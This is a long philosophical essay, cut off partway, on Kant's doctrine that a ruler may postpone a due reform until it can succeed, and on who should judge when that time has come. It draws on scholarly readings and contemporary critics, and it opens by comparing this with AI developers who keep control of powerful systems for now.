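# Who decides when reform is due: Kant's permission to delay, and AI developers who hold control for now

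## Kant's permission to postpone reform, and its limits

The permission to postpone reform is a doctrine in the political philosophy of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). A ruler whose state has an unjust constitution must reform it, Kant held, but may wait until the reform can succeed. The doctrine raises a question that reaches well beyond eighteenth-century monarchy. When someone holds power, admits that others should have a share in it and says that the time has not yet come, who decides when it has? Companies that develop advanced AI now put a similar case. Some of them control very capable systems without a public mandate, say that they do so for everyone's benefit, and give safety or competition as the reason to keep control for the time being. Should they judge for themselves when that time is over, or should an event or date fixed in advance settle it? (The delay in question is delay in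 sharing or giving up control. Whether anyone should slow down the building of AI is a separate matter.)

The doctrine comes from Kant's short essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795), which sets out the terms of a lasting peace in the form of a treaty. Six preliminary articles forbid certain practices between states, three definitive articles describe the order that states should build, and supplements and appendices follow. Permission to delay appears twice, just after the preliminary articles (8:347) and in the first appendix (8:372–373). The citations give the volume and page of the standard German edition.

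### Why bad law is better than none

Kant's reasons for patience start from his view that the purpose of a state is a rightful condition, in which public law, made as if by the united will of all, secures everyone's freedom equally. He uses "freedom" here to mean obeying only those external laws to which one could have consented, and "equality" to mean that nobody can bind another person by law without coming under the same law. He calls the constitution that fits this idea republican. It is representative, and it separates making laws from executing them. Most European states in 1795 fell far short of it.

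Kant objects to the state of nature, the alternative to a state, because it has no court to settle disputes, and his objection holds even if nobody there is wicked. If two farmers claim the same strip of land, one of them may well be right, but without a court he has only his opinion against his neighbour's, and if he puts up a fence he imposes a private judgement by force. Neither man has any security that the other will leave him alone. Kant even says that a neighbour injures me merely by living beside me outside any common law, and that I may compel him either to join me under one or to move away. He holds that everyone who can affect anyone else must live under some civil constitution. *The Postulate of Public Right*, a short book on Kant's legal philosophy, puts this claim at the centre of his whole practical thought. It treats the necessity of a civil legal condition as a postulate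 of practical reason, and the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant's main legal work of 1797, as spelling out its content.

Even under a bad constitution, an autocrat's courts can settle the farmers' quarrel over the fence, which a plan for a better constitution cannot yet do. If reformers pull down the old order before its successor exists, they may be left with no state at all, and so no court to settle the quarrel. Kant concludes that even a constitution that conforms to right only to a small degree is better than none. This is a serious reason for patience, but it applies only when reform risks the loss of public law altogether, not when change would merely be inconvenient or make the ruler less comfortable.

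### What must stop at once and what may wait

All six preliminary articles are prohibitions, and Kant sorts them into two kinds. Strict laws (*leges strictae*) apply in all circumstances and require immediate compliance. They ban peace treaties with a secret reservation for a future war, forcible interference in another state's constitution, and the use of assassins, poisoners and similar means in wartime. Wide laws (*leges latae*) are equally laws but leave some discretion over when to carry them out. They ban standing armies, national debt contracted for use against other states, and the acquisition of another state by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift.

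One can see roughly why the line falls where it does. A ruler obeys the ban on poisoners by not hiring any, and has nothing to dismantle first. A treaty with a secret reservation is in Kant's eyes only a truce, so a ruler who postpones honesty about it has already broken the rule. Armies and debts have piled up over decades, and somebody has to unwind them. (The article on armies itself says that they shall disappear "in time".)

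Kant allows a ruler to delay restoring freedom to a state that has been absorbed by another, but not until the "Greek calends". The emperor Augustus used this phrase for a day that would never come, because the calends were the first day of the Roman month and the Greeks had no calends. Kant permits delay so that haste does not damage the goal, and whoever delays must act "without, however, losing sight of the end".

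### The inherited state

Kant argues the point in detail only for the second article, which concerns the acquisition of states by inheritance. Ruling families had reshaped the map of Europe by intermarrying and inheriting whole countries. Kant objects that this treats a state like a piece of land, when it is a society of human beings whom only the state itself may command or dispose of. He compares attaching one state to another to grafting a tree that already has its own roots, and says it turns a moral person into an object. He allows that a prince may inherit the right to govern a kingdom, which gives the kingdom a ruler but doesn't make the prince its owner.

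Suppose the king of a large state holds a small one that his grandfather inherited, and that everybody at the time thought the inheritance was lawful. The king now accepts Kant's article. From today he may not inherit, buy or swap for any other state. He also owes the small state its freedom, but he may keep hold of it while he arranges the return. Perhaps its courts now answer to judges in his capital, and its treasury no longer exists. If he withdrew his officials tomorrow, the inhabitants might have no working law, or might fall to the next dynasty with a claim. Either outcome would defeat the purpose of the article he was trying to obey.

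This distinction between taking and keeping relies on a "permissive law", and Kant knew that people doubted whether such a law could exist. A law makes an action necessary, while a permission leaves it open, so a permissive law would have to require something that nobody can be required to do. Brecher (2025), in *Kant on Permissive Law*, shows that this contradiction arises only if the law and the permission have the same object. In the king's case the objects differ, because Kant prohibits a way of acquiring states but permits rulers, for a time, to keep states already acquired that way.

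Good faith matters here too. Kant calls the old possession "putative" because the public opinion of its day treated it as lawful. He compares it with what people hold when they pass from the state of nature into a civil condition. They may keep for the present what they took under the earlier, looser assumptions, but a similar acquisition after the passage would be an infringement and would have to end as soon as its illegality came to light. So if the king's son acquires a third state by marriage next year, he has no claim to a period of grace, however awkward the return may be. The permission covers holders of power whom earlier rules allowed to take it, but not someone who takes it knowing better.

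While the permission lasts, it gives the king protection against outsiders as well as extra time. As Brecher points out, other states may not force him to restore the small state's freedom immediately, and he may rightfully resist them if they try.

### Until the constitution is ripe

In the first appendix, which Jonathan Bennett put into plain modern English in 2010 as part of *Toward Perpetual Peace*, the defect lies in the constitution of the ruler's own state. Rulers who discover a fault that nobody could have prevented have a duty to find out how to repair it as soon as possible, even at a cost to themselves. But Kant thinks it absurd to demand that they rush at every fault the moment it turns up. They might tear apart the bond that holds a civil society together before a better constitution is ready to replace the old one. (He makes a separate allowance for states in danger from their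 neighbours.)

In a footnote that Brecher quotes, Kant says that "permissive laws of reason" let an unjust system of public law continue until it has by itself become ripe for a complete overthrow, or until peaceful means have made it almost ripe. A system is ripe, then, when a reform can go through without defeating its own purpose. Brecher suggests that Kant probably had in mind the Habsburg emperor Joseph II and his hasty reforms in Austria, so the danger was real to readers in 1795.

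Ripeness is harder to apply to constitutional reform than to the king's case, where an observer can tell whether the small state is free again. A constitution can always come nearer to the republican ideal, and a ruler who has repaired one fault can find that the time is not ripe to repair the next. Kant does require those in power to adopt the maxim of repairing such defects, so that the state moves steadily closer to the best constitution, but he doesn't specify how steady that progress must be.

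Kant worries more about excuses for injustice than about hasty reform. Reformers who act or propose measures too hastily will, he thinks, collide with nature, and experience will gradually bring them onto a better course. Politicians who excuse unjust principles on the pretext that human nature is incapable of anything better make improvement impossible, and so perpetuate the wrong. This is awkward for anyone who wants to cite Kant as an authority for waiting. It is also in slight tension with the permission itself, which presupposes that some hasty reforms do damage that experience will not simply put right. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two is to say that excuse-making is the graver danger except when public law itself is at stake, in which case haste is.

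### What a ruler owes while he waits

Brecher derives the limits of the permission from its source, the prohibition or its grounds. The king may wait only for the sake of the duty he is postponing, and in the meantime he may not do anything that would work against that duty.

A ruler who postpones reform may not add to the wrong in the meantime. For an inherited state, this means that the ban on new acquisitions takes effect at once. Under an unjust constitution, Kant says that a ruler who survives a revolution may not use it as a pretext for heavier oppression and should treat it as nature's call for fundamental reform. Kant condemns rebellion, but he holds that once a revolution has produced a more lawful constitution, nobody may lead the people back to the old one. The permission to delay reform therefore does not extend to restoring an injustice that has ended.

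The reason for waiting must also be that acting now would defeat the aim. It is not enough that reform is expensive or unwelcome, or that the present ruler governs well, though this last reason is probably the most appealing. Kant replies that nobody reigned better than the Roman emperors Titus and Marcus Aurelius, yet Titus left the throne to Domitian and Marcus Aurelius left it to Commodus. Both successors were known early enough to be unfit, and a good constitution would have kept them out. Good conduct by whoever holds power is therefore very weak evidence about whether the arrangement that leaves them in charge should continue.

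Kant's permission to delay comes with a duty to make reforms in keeping with the ideal of public right, and he thinks a ruler can begin before the constitution changes. The ruler can use absolute power in a republican spirit, as if he held it on behalf of the people, and the people may in time become able to legislate for themselves. Kant's example is Frederick II of Prussia, though he writes pointedly that Frederick "at least said" he was merely the first servant of the state. A king who keeps the small state for ten years without training judges for it is simply keeping it, not postponing its freedom in Kant's sense.

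Kant also forbids postponing reform to the Greek calends, a date that does not exist. This rules out "never" and any date that amounts to never, but it sets no deadline. A king who sincerely believes every autumn that next year will be better never names a nonexistent day. To object to his delay, one has to return to the other conditions and ask whether release this year would defeat its purpose and whether his preparations are serious. Those are matters of judgement, and Kant names no one but the ruler to judge them in either passage. In a note published two years before the essay, Kant was uneasy about the habit of calling a people unripe for freedom.

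### How long, and who has to show it

Kant scholars disagree about what kind of rule a permissive law is, and how firmly the limits bind depends partly on the answer. The dispute is mostly about texts, but each position affects how long a holder may wait, and whether he must justify the delay or his critics must prove that it has gone on too long.

Reinhard Brandt set out what was long the common view. As Brecher reports it, Brandt held that a permissive law provisionally permits something that remains prohibited as such. Force may temporarily take the place of right, and others may not press their rightful claims, because legal institutions would otherwise never come into being. On this view, the king's hold on the small state is wrong for as long as it lasts, but he is permitted to keep it for now. Notes from Kant's lectures of 1793–94 seem to support Brandt, since they describe conditions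 under which might may take the place of right.

If the wrong never stops being a wrong, the king has to justify the delay. His subjects have a claim against him the whole time, and the permissive law only bars them from enforcing it. He may even owe them something afterwards for the years of waiting. How long he may delay is less clear, since "provisionally" doesn't specify a length of time. Lea Ypi's *A Permissive Theory of Territorial Rights* (2012), which reads permissive laws in a related way, argues that an act that conflicts with right may be justified at one moment because it is the only path to a rightful order, but that this does not justify it later, when other paths may be open. On this view, the king cannot justify delaying reform this year by pointing out that delay was permitted last year.

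Brecher thinks Brandt's view makes Kant contradict himself, because reason would forbid an act and also allow that same act to break the prohibition. Kant says explicitly that the permissions are not exceptions to the rule of right. Brecher observes that the lecture notes permit force in the state of nature only as the means of founding a legal order, and that using it there is even a duty. On this reading, a permissive law is a licence that belongs to the prohibition itself, so the king who waits because he must is doing something really permitted.

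The evidence for this is in Kant's remarks on how to write a permissive law. He disliked statutes that forbid something and then add "except Nos. 1, 2, 3", with no principle for when the list should end. He wanted the prohibition itself to state the conditions, as precisely as a formula in mathematics. Written this way, the rule for the inherited state might be that no state may hold another unless it acquired that state in good faith under earlier rules and immediate release would defeat that state's freedom, and then only while it prepares the release. The formula also shows where Kant departs from the textbooks he taught from, in which Gottfried Achenwall and Alexander Baumgarten explained a permissive law as one that lets one person act and commands everyone else not to interfere. Brecher argues that for Kant the prohibition and the permission address the same person, in this case the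 king.

This reading sets the tightest limit on duration. The ruler may postpone reform only to the extent that, and for as long as, delay is necessary to make the reform possible. Once delay is no longer necessary, he is in breach, and no category of tolerated injustice excuses him. Since the conditions are part of the rule, it seems fair that whoever relies on them should have to show that they hold, much as someone claiming a tax exemption usually has to prove that he qualifies.

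Brecher's reading fits the essay better than Brandt's, but it has a drawback. Kant does describe the surviving order as afflicted with injustice. Brecher replies that the law permits the ruler to delay the remedy but does not approve the injustice. This distinction is real, but the people who live under the old constitution are unlikely to notice it. If the ruler did no wrong by waiting, they also have less to hold against him afterwards than they would on Brandt's reading.

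Joachim Hruschka and B. Sharon Byrd argue that a permissive law in the *Doctrine of Right* confers a legal power rather than lifting a ban. No law commands or forbids taking first possession of an unowned field, but the permissive law makes that act oblige everyone else to keep off, which it would not otherwise do. Neither of them extends this reading to *Perpetual Peace*, where they agree that permissive laws allow what is otherwise prohibited. Applying it there would produce a very different doctrine of delay. The ruler's hold on power would resemble the first taker's hold on the field, a title that stands until a challenger proves a better one.

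Brecher disputes the power-conferring reading even where it seems to fit best, partly over the meaning of the phrase *nicht allemal*. Kant says that an authorization under a permissive law would *nicht allemal* concern an indifferent action, since no special law is necessary for such an action. Hruschka takes the phrase as "not always", which leaves room for some indifferent actions that do need a permissive law. Brecher takes it as "not in any case", but acknowledges that Kant uses it in Hruschka's sense twice elsewhere in the same introduction. Kant's reason applies to every indifferent action, however, which favours Brecher. On either view, keeping an unjust constitution is not an indifferent action, so the analogy with the field does not help a ruler who delays reform.

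Critics have long complained that Kant describes a perfectly just society without explaining how an unjust one should get there. Jacob Weinrib replied in 2014 that the permissive law of public right, a neglected part of the theory, explains how existing unjust societies are to move progressively closer to the ideal. If that is the permission's purpose, a delay is justified by the progress it is part of. A ruler would therefore have to show what has changed, rather than list new obstacles, to justify the delay. If the constitution is no closer to the ideal after twenty years, the delay is no longer justified, even if the reasons for waiting sounded fair in each of those years.

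Klein (2022) argues in *Permissive Laws and Teleology in Kant's Juridical and Political Philosophy* that no current reading fully explains how Kant uses the concept of permissive law. Klein proposes connecting it with practical teleology, which is reasoning about the ends that human action and history ought to serve, and treating the system of rights itself as part of that reasoning. This approach has some merit for the passages on delay, because a reform can be ripe only in relation to some end. But a judgement about ends is harder to check than a judgement about whether a condition holds. Two honest observers could agree on every fact about the king's courts and treasury and still disagree about whether another five years of delay would serve the end. Of the readings that apply to the 1795 essay, this one probably gives whoever holds power the most latitude, and it makes the burden of proof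 hardest to assign.

The concept of a permissive law may also be incoherent. The historian Brian Tierney, in the summary by Klein that Brecher quotes, stresses the "systematic-conceptual unfitness" of such laws. If Tierney is right, the duty to reform would remain, and only the special permission to wait would be lost. A ruler who wanted to delay would have to rely on a more ordinary principle, which Kant also accepts, that nobody has a duty to do what he cannot do. That principle would excuse a ruler who cannot yet carry out the reform, and arguably one who would leave nothing to reform by acting now, but not one who merely thinks it wiser to wait. Rejecting permissive laws altogether therefore leads to a position quite close to Brecher's condition of necessity, and the ruler still has to make the case for delay.

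### Why provisional right is no title to rule

Kant's notion of provisional right also looks useful for these questions, and some writers on political transition have built on it. They extend the word "provisional" from rights to duties, and then to whole political arrangements that are unjust but on their way to something better. The objection is that Kant uses the word only for rights that people acquire in the state of nature.

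Kant argues indirectly that the two farmers must be able to have land as their own. If no one could rightfully own usable things, freedom would put those things beyond all use and so contradict itself. But one farmer cannot bind everyone else just by fencing a field, because only a common public will could do that. His right is therefore real but open to dispute until there is a court to settle it. "Provisional" means unsettled in this way, not temporary, and the argument behind it was not advice on how to run a defective state until a better one arrives.

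The objection seems correct, but it does not undermine the two passages of *Perpetual Peace*, which are about transition. They describe a strict duty but let a ruler choose when to perform it, so that he does not defeat its purpose. If the objection is correct, a ruler or company that happens to be in control cannot use Kant's account of property to claim a provisional right to govern until a better order arrives. On that account, a farmer's provisional right to a field gives him a duty to enter a common legal order in which his neighbour can contest it. The permission to delay reform gives a ruler more time to do what he already owes, but it does not give him a right to the power he holds.

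## Who decides that the time has come

Suppose that in the fifth year of the king's delay, the people of the small state tell him that their courts can now manage without his. The king thinks their courts need another five years. At least one side is wrong, though both may be honest. In an essay published two years before *Perpetual Peace*, on the common saying that a thing may be right in theory but useless in practice, Kant explained why the king's opinion prevails. His reason is that any other arrangement would leave the state without a final judge, not that kings are wiser than their subjects.

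### No judge above the sovereign

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant supposes for the sake of argument that the people may judge how the constitution should be run, and that they disagree with the ruler. He asks, "Who is to decide which side is right?" Neither side can judge its own case, so they would need an umpire above both. But a head of state is by definition the one person or body who can coerce everyone else and whom nobody can coerce. The umpire would therefore be the real head of state, and if anyone could challenge the umpire, there would have to be another above him, and so on. Kant concludes that the decision must rest with whoever controls the final enforcement of public law.

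His ban on resistance follows from this and has no exceptions, even when the ruler has governed tyrannically and so broken the "original contract". (This contract is a test for laws rather than a historical agreement. A law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it.) The textbook author Achenwall had allowed a people to take up arms when enduring the ruler's injustices was more dangerous than fighting him. Kant replies that each side will weigh the dangers in its own favour. The subjects will point to their suffering and the ruler to their insubordination. He adds that we admire the founders of Swiss, Dutch and British liberty because they won, and that readers of history would think they deserved execution if they had lost.

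A constitution cannot grant a right of resistance either. If a clause let the people overthrow a king who broke his agreement with them, a public body would have to apply it. That body would be a second head of state, and a third would then be needed to judge between the first two. Kant observes that the British settlement of 1688 has no such clause, and that the men who drove out James II pretended instead that he had abdicated. Reform must therefore come from above. In his drafts for the essay, Kant wrote that it must originate in the sovereign's own will and proceed gradually.

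This is hard to reconcile with his complaint about the state of nature. A king who decides when he must give up a territory is, like each of the two farmers, both a party to the dispute and its judge. Kant accepts the unfairness because he thinks bad law is better than none, and without a final judge there would be no law.

That defence works only in part. The regress shows that every dispute needs someone with the final word, but not that the same person must have it in all of them, least of all in a dispute about how long he stays in power. A court with sole authority over the succession can settle that question without governing anything else. Kant would presumably ask who will compel a king who ignores the court. That is a fair question about force, but the people of the small state were asking who may judge, and Kant himself separates the two. He says that the people have inalienable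 rights against the ruler, and he calls Hobbes's view that a ruler can do no injustice to a citizen "quite terrifying". He allows the people to make their own judgements about those rights, but not to coerce the ruler.

Kant's essay also draws a distinction that bears directly on timing. He holds that a legislator can always tell whether a law accords with right, because he only has to ask whether a whole people could agree to it, but that he may be wrong about whether it is prudent. For example, subjects who think a war unnecessary can't call a tax to pay for it unjust, since the war may be unavoidable and they aren't entitled to judge that. But if the tax falls on some landowners and spares others of the same class, subjects can see that it is unjust without knowing anything about the war, and may protest.

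The king's duty to free the small state is a matter of right, but whether to delay doing so is a judgement of prudence. Kant leaves that decision to the ruler, though he admits that rulers err in judgements of this kind. A postponement is also as hard to condemn as the war tax, because it is always possible that the delay is necessary.

### Gentz and Rehberg

The *Berlinische Monatsschrift* published Kant's essay in September 1793 and had printed two replies by February 1794. Both were by government officials who admired Kant's philosophy and disliked the French Revolution.

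Friedrich Gentz had been Kant's student and helped proofread one of his major books. He accepted most of Kant's theory, including the claim that there can be no legal right to revolution, but asked what protects people from a despot they may not resist. Kant's answer seemed to be that a subject "must be able to assume" that his ruler means him no injustice. Gentz thought a ruler's sense of duty was "a very unreliable guarantor" for people with so much at stake. He wanted positive laws to divide and limit public power and protect free expression, and he thought only experience of government could teach anyone how to write them. He thought an absolute ban on rebellion would be tolerable only if Kant could show how to prevent the need to rebel.

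Gentz did not want the people to rule, and he called a self-governing people a thousand-headed monster. His objection is harder to dismiss because his distrust of a ruler's conscience did not come from support for democracy.

The second reply, Rehberg's *On the relationship between theory and practice* (published in February 1794 and first translated into English in 2020), attacks Kant from the opposite direction. Every existing state, Rehberg points out, recognised hereditary estates, which Kant's test condemns. If only a constitution that fits the ideal is legitimate, then no existing one is, and people are obliged, not merely entitled, to destroy them all. Applying the ideal to the human world must therefore end in "the complete dismantling of the present civil constitutions". Rehberg largely agrees with Kant's conclusions about revolution but thinks that Kant's premises contradict them.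 He proposes to stop deriving constitutions from pure principles. A system derived that way would suit a republic of gods, he says, in Rousseau's phrase, but actual civil rights depend on agreement, inherited circumstances and judgements about what is beneficial. On that view hereditary privilege is not wrong in itself, and nobody needs to set a time for ending it.

Rehberg thus offers a choice between demolition now and no claim at all. The permission to delay is a good answer to him, because a duty can bind a ruler before the time comes to perform it. But the answer depends on someone judging when that time has come, and Gentz complained that the judge is a ruler held to the duty only by his conscience. Kant can't easily satisfy both critics, because the more discretion he gives the ruler to meet Rehberg's objection, the more he has to rely on the guarantor that Gentz thought unreliable.

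Rehberg also argues that, in abstract theory, a people may lack sound judgement about how to govern but does have it about who should be allowed to govern. If this is denied, subjects may not even side with their lawful ruler against a lucky usurper, and unconditional obedience exposes every throne to seizure. This weakens the good-faith limit on the permission to delay. If subjects must obey whoever holds power, a man who seized the small state last month can announce, as a lawful ruler can, that it isn't ready for freedom, and his subjects may not act on the difference between the two.

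### The moral politician

The journal's editor suggested that Kant answer his critics. Kant declined, with some sharp remarks about Rehberg, and he doesn't reply to either man by name in *Perpetual Peace*. But its first appendix takes up both complaints by describing three kinds of political actor.

Kant's moral politician practises political prudence only within the limits of right, and he uses the permission to delay as Kant meant it. The despotizing moralist wants what right requires but offends against prudence by reforming too hastily. Kant feared the political moralist more, because he makes excuses for not reforming. The political moralist makes up a morality to suit the statesman's advantage, and although he concedes that the ideal is correct, he treats whatever constitution exists as the best one.

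Kant lists habits that identify the political moralist, who seizes what he wants and justifies it afterwards. When his conduct drives the people to revolt, he blames their unruliness. He also sets the leading men against one another and against the people. The list is useful because outsiders can observe these habits, but it doesn't include postponement. A minister can say every year that the province isn't ready without doing any of these things.

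Kant requires a ruler who delays reform to keep moving towards the best constitution. This limits the reasons he can give for waiting, but it sets no deadline. He can't say that the people will never be fit for freedom, or that the present arrangement suits him. The moral politician and the political moralist could still issue the same decree of postponement, with the same preamble, and differ only in their motives.

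The political theorist Reidar Maliks raises a modern version of the problem when he asks who determines that a regime has no will to reform. Kant offers no procedure for deciding this. A defender of Kant might say that subjects owe patience only to a ruler who intends to reform, but a stalling ruler will insist that he does. Unless someone may reject his claim, the condition has no effect. But if the people may reject it and act on that judgement, they regain the power to judge that the ban on resistance took from them.

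Deciding when to reform also requires prediction, and part of Kant's case against the political moralist is that nobody can predict political consequences reliably. A ruler who wants an obedient and prosperous people might be severe with them or flatter their vanity, and Kant says history has examples on both sides. We can't trace the whole chain of causes, he thinks, whereas our duty is plain. But to call a reform unripe is to predict that acting now would defeat its purpose, so the moral politician has to make the kind of forecast that Kant thinks people make badly. Kant could reply that the moral politician needs the forecast only to decide when to reform, not whether to. That is true, but the timing is what the king and the small state disagree about.

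The passage hardest to reconcile with all this trust in character is in *Perpetual Peace*. Some objected that a republic would need its citizens to be angels. Kant answers that even "a nation of devils" could set up a state, if they were intelligent. Each of them wants general laws but is secretly inclined to exempt himself. The constitution must therefore make their selfish intentions check one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no such intentions. He adds that a good constitution is more likely to produce good morals than to arise from them.

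A designer who takes this seriously should also plan for a ruler who is a devil and has secretly exempted himself from the duty to reform. The checks may work only after somebody has introduced a republican constitution, but Kant says in the first appendix that states begin in force, and that one can hardly count on the founder's moral sentiments to make him leave the constitution to the people's common will. Gentz's view is very close to this.

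### The pen and the philosophers

Kant's main protection for subjects who may not resist is the freedom to publish. Subjects must assume that the ruler means them no injustice, so they must attribute any they suffer to his mistakes or his ignorance of what his laws will do. To assume that he never makes mistakes would be to treat him as divinely inspired. Citizens must therefore be free to tell him in print where he has gone wrong, and a ruler who silences them deprives himself of knowledge on which he would have acted. Kant calls freedom of the pen "the only safeguard of the rights of the people", though he requires writers to respect the existing constitution.

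This safeguard helps a good deal with questions of fact. If the king says that the small state has no trained judges, a lawyer there can print the names of forty. The king must then give way or find another reason, which readers can compare with the first. But such criticism helps most when the ruler wants to know the truth. A king who delays because he likes having the territory already knows about the forty judges. He also decides which pamphlets overstep the limits of respect. And the whole argument presumes good will, which Gentz had refused to do.

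Public critics can also apply Kant's test that a legislator may not impose on a people what that people could not impose on itself. His example is a law that fixes the doctrines of a church for ever. No people could make such a law, because it would stop their descendants from correcting mistakes and learning more. By the same reasoning, a decree that the small state shall never be free would be void. This is the closest Kant comes in the essay to a time limit, but it applies only to a ruler who openly declares something permanent, so it does not rule out a king who postpones release for ten years and later for another ten.

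*Perpetual Peace* adds a hearing for philosophers, which Kant presents, with some irony, as the one secret article of his treaty. States armed for war are to consider what philosophers think about the conditions of peace. Governments would find it undignified to ask their own subjects for instruction, so they should do it silently, by letting philosophers speak in public. Kant doesn't want philosophers to become kings, because he thinks holding power inevitably corrupts the free judgement of reason. If so, the ruler is badly placed to judge whether a reform is ripe, and it is surprising that the appendix that follows leaves that judgement with him. The state has to hear the philosophers, but it need not prefer their principles to the opinions of its own jurists or act by any particular day.

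### What a ruler could say openly

The second appendix contains a test that doesn't depend on anyone's good character. Kant says that an action affecting the rights of others is wrong if its maxim (the principle on which the person acts) is incompatible with publicity. Suppose I can succeed only by keeping my principle secret, because everyone would oppose me if I announced it. Kant thinks such universal and predictable opposition can come only from the injustice with which the principle threatens everyone. One of his examples is a large state that plans to annex a smaller one lying between its provinces. If it announced the plan in advance, the small states would unite against it or other powers would compete for the territory.

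Now apply the test to the king. His maxim might be to say that he is waiting for the courts to improve, and to keep the territory whatever happens to them. He couldn't announce that. The small state's lawyers would stop cooperating with his officials, and nobody would believe his next promise. The publicity test therefore rules out delay on a pretext, and it does so more sharply than the portrait of the moral politician, since one asks what would happen if the king declared his policy instead of trying to see into his heart. (Someone still has to work out what his real policy is.)

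But Kant first uses the test against rebels, with an uncomfortable result. A people founding a state couldn't announce that it would use force against the ruler in certain circumstances, because it would then be claiming power over him and he would not be the head of state. The ruler, however, can announce that he will put the leaders of any rebellion to death, even if they believe that he broke the fundamental laws first. His power is irresistible, so the announcement can't harm him.

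Kant sees the problem, at least in general terms. Failing the publicity test proves that a policy is wrong, but later in the appendix he warns that passing it doesn't prove that the policy is just, because whoever has decisive supremacy need not hide his maxims.

This is a serious limit in a dispute about delay. If no one can match the king's army, he can declare that he will keep the small state until he thinks it ready, that he alone will judge, and that he won't say what would persuade him. Announcing the policy does it no harm, because nobody can frustrate it. The test is therefore least informative about the most powerful holders, whose delays are the hardest for other people to do anything about.

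Kant also sketches a positive principle, though he leaves its explanation for another occasion: maxims that *need* publicity in order to succeed agree with both right and politics. The king could follow such a maxim by publishing a list of what the small state's courts must be able to do before he leaves, and inviting its lawyers to meet it. This couldn't work in secret, since nobody can prepare for requirements they haven't seen. It would also make his later judgement much easier to check, because anyone could compare the courts with the list. Kant doesn't require any ruler to do this, but it is probably the most promising idea in the appendix for someone who wants to limit a ruler's choice of date as well as his excuses for delay.

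### Revolution as a warning

The remaining reply appeals to the ruler's fear of revolution. Kant forbids revolution but expects bad constitutions to produce it. A deposed ruler becomes a subject again and may not rebel to recover his throne, although he need not fear a trial for how he governed. Kant writes elsewhere in *Perpetual Peace* that if people neglect what right requires, it will come about in the end anyway, "although with a great deal of trouble".

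This is the only one of Kant's replies that gives a ruler a reason to reform sooner. A selfish king who may lose everything later has reason to give something up earlier, and that would persuade even one of Kant's intelligent devils. But the king can't know when the danger will become acute, and by the time he finds out, it may be too late to offer reforms. Unrest may also persuade him to wait, because it makes the people seem too disorderly to govern themselves. And the warning means little to a ruler whose power really is irresistible, as Kant assumes a sovereign's to be.

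Public quiet may mean little under a mild government as well. Kant remarks that any constitution that lasts long enough, whatever its faults, accustoms people to judge their happiness and their rights by the peaceful state of things they know, and to prefer it to the dangerous task of looking for something better. So a ruler who has delayed reform for thirty years without trouble can't treat the quiet as evidence that he was right to delay.

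### Four possible judges

Kant shows that somebody has to decide when reform is due, but not that it must be the holder, meaning whoever has power now and owes the reform. There are at least three other candidates, each prone to its own kind of error.

The person who holds power usually knows the most about the courts and the treasury, and can carry out whatever he decides. His typical mistake is to decide too late that reform is due. He can make it honestly, because he has more to lose from handing over power than from keeping it another year.

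The people subject to the holder know better than anyone how the delay harms them. Critics usually fear that these people will decide too early that reform is due, underestimate the risks, and split into factions once the old order has gone. Kant's remark about habit suggests that they may also decide too late, or never raise the question. They may also have no way to give a verdict, because the assembly they would need may be what the reform is supposed to create.

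A third party, such as a neighbouring state, a court or a commission of experts, has the advantage of being outside the quarrel. But it will often know less than the holder, and it may have aims of its own. The king's neighbour, for example, may want the small state for himself. If the third party can force the holder to comply, it becomes the new holder, much as in Kant's regress. If it can only advise, the holder can ignore it. Published advice still has some value, because the king can no longer say that only he is in a position to know. Kant's ban on forcible interference in another state's constitution allows such advice.

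The fourth option is to fix a rule in advance. In the first year the king might bind himself to withdraw his officials in the eighth, or as soon as the small state has thirty trained judges. Such an external trigger makes reform due whether or not he agrees at the time, and he chooses it before he knows what excuses for delay he will have. Its weakness is that it can't account for what he failed to foresee. If an epidemic killed half the judges in the seventh year, reform would still be due in the eighth. Under the other rule, reform would be due once the state had thirty trained judges, even if twenty-nine of them were in the king's pay.

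Somebody also has to write the rule, interpret it and refrain from repealing it. In *Ambiguous Sovereignty*, Bailey (2023) disputes the now dominant reading on which Kant places politics wholly under law. Bailey argues that law can't subordinate the sovereign's political judgement, because that judgement is one of the conditions that make a legal system possible. If Bailey is right, no rule can remove the need to trust somebody's judgement, and a king who can make a rule can usually unmake it. The rule still changes what he has to do to keep the small state. Without it he could do nothing, but now he has to break or repeal it on a date everybody knew in advance.

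## How a justified delay becomes endless

A king who has bound himself to no rule can keep the small state for as long as he has a good reason, and every year he can say that the people are not ready to be free. Kant attacked this reason in 1793, in a long footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (6:188). He objects that even clever men say a people struggling for civil freedom is not yet ripe for it, and say the same of a landowner's serfs and of mankind in general with regard to freedom of belief. If that were so, Kant replies, freedom would never arrive, because people can't ripen for freedom unless they are already free. He grants that their first attempts will be crude, and usually more painful and dangerous than life under someone else's orders and care, but he says they can learn to use their powers well only by using them.

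Two years later, *Perpetual Peace* allowed rulers to wait until a constitution was ripe for reform. The two texts seem to contradict each other. If nobody ripens without freedom, a ruler who withholds freedom until people are ripe prevents them from ripening.

Kant mostly answers this later in the same note. He does not object if those in power postpone the release "far, very far, into the future" because circumstances at the time constrain them. He objects to the principle that people who have once been unfree are essentially unfit for freedom, and that others may therefore go on keeping them from it. Anyone who acts on that principle, he says, usurps God's prerogative, who created men for freedom. Kant grants that the principle makes ruling more convenient, but asks whether it is also more just.

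The two texts are therefore best reconciled by reading ripeness, in *Perpetual Peace*, as a property of the constitution and its circumstances, not of the people's character. A king may wait because an army stands on the border or because no court exists to take over from his own, but not because he thinks the inhabitants lack judgement. Circumstances and people can't be fully separated, though, since a state without trained judges lacks both an institution and people with the necessary skill. People can learn some skills, such as court procedure, while the king is still in charge, but they learn others, such as accepting the result of a lost vote, only through practice. Under the note, the king may not demand practised judgement from people he has never let practise. He may still hand over the district courts this year and the treasury later, so that each step prepares people for the next.

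Kant's freedom of the pen also matters here, because people ripen by using it. In *A response to the question What is Enlightenment* (1784), he holds that enlightenment can come only from the public use of reason, meaning what someone writes as a scholar for the whole reading public. A ruler may quite tightly restrict the private use of reason, meaning the reasoning of a person in a civil post. An official in the small state must therefore collect the king's tax but may publish an essay against it. If the king forbids the essay, he stops the learning that was supposed to end his delay.

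Even so, a king who has read the note can simply stop calling his subjects unfit and blame the circumstances of the time instead.

### The swimmer and the leading-strings

Thomas Babington Macaulay made Kant's point in *Milton* (1825). Many politicians, he wrote, think it self-evident that no people should be free until they are fit to use their freedom. He compared them to the fool who would not go into the water until he had learnt to swim. If people have to become wise and good in slavery before anyone frees them, they "may indeed wait forever". Macaulay expected opinions to be violent at first after liberation, but he thought that within a few years people would learn to reason, hostile theories would correct each other, and a system of justice and order would come out of the chaos.

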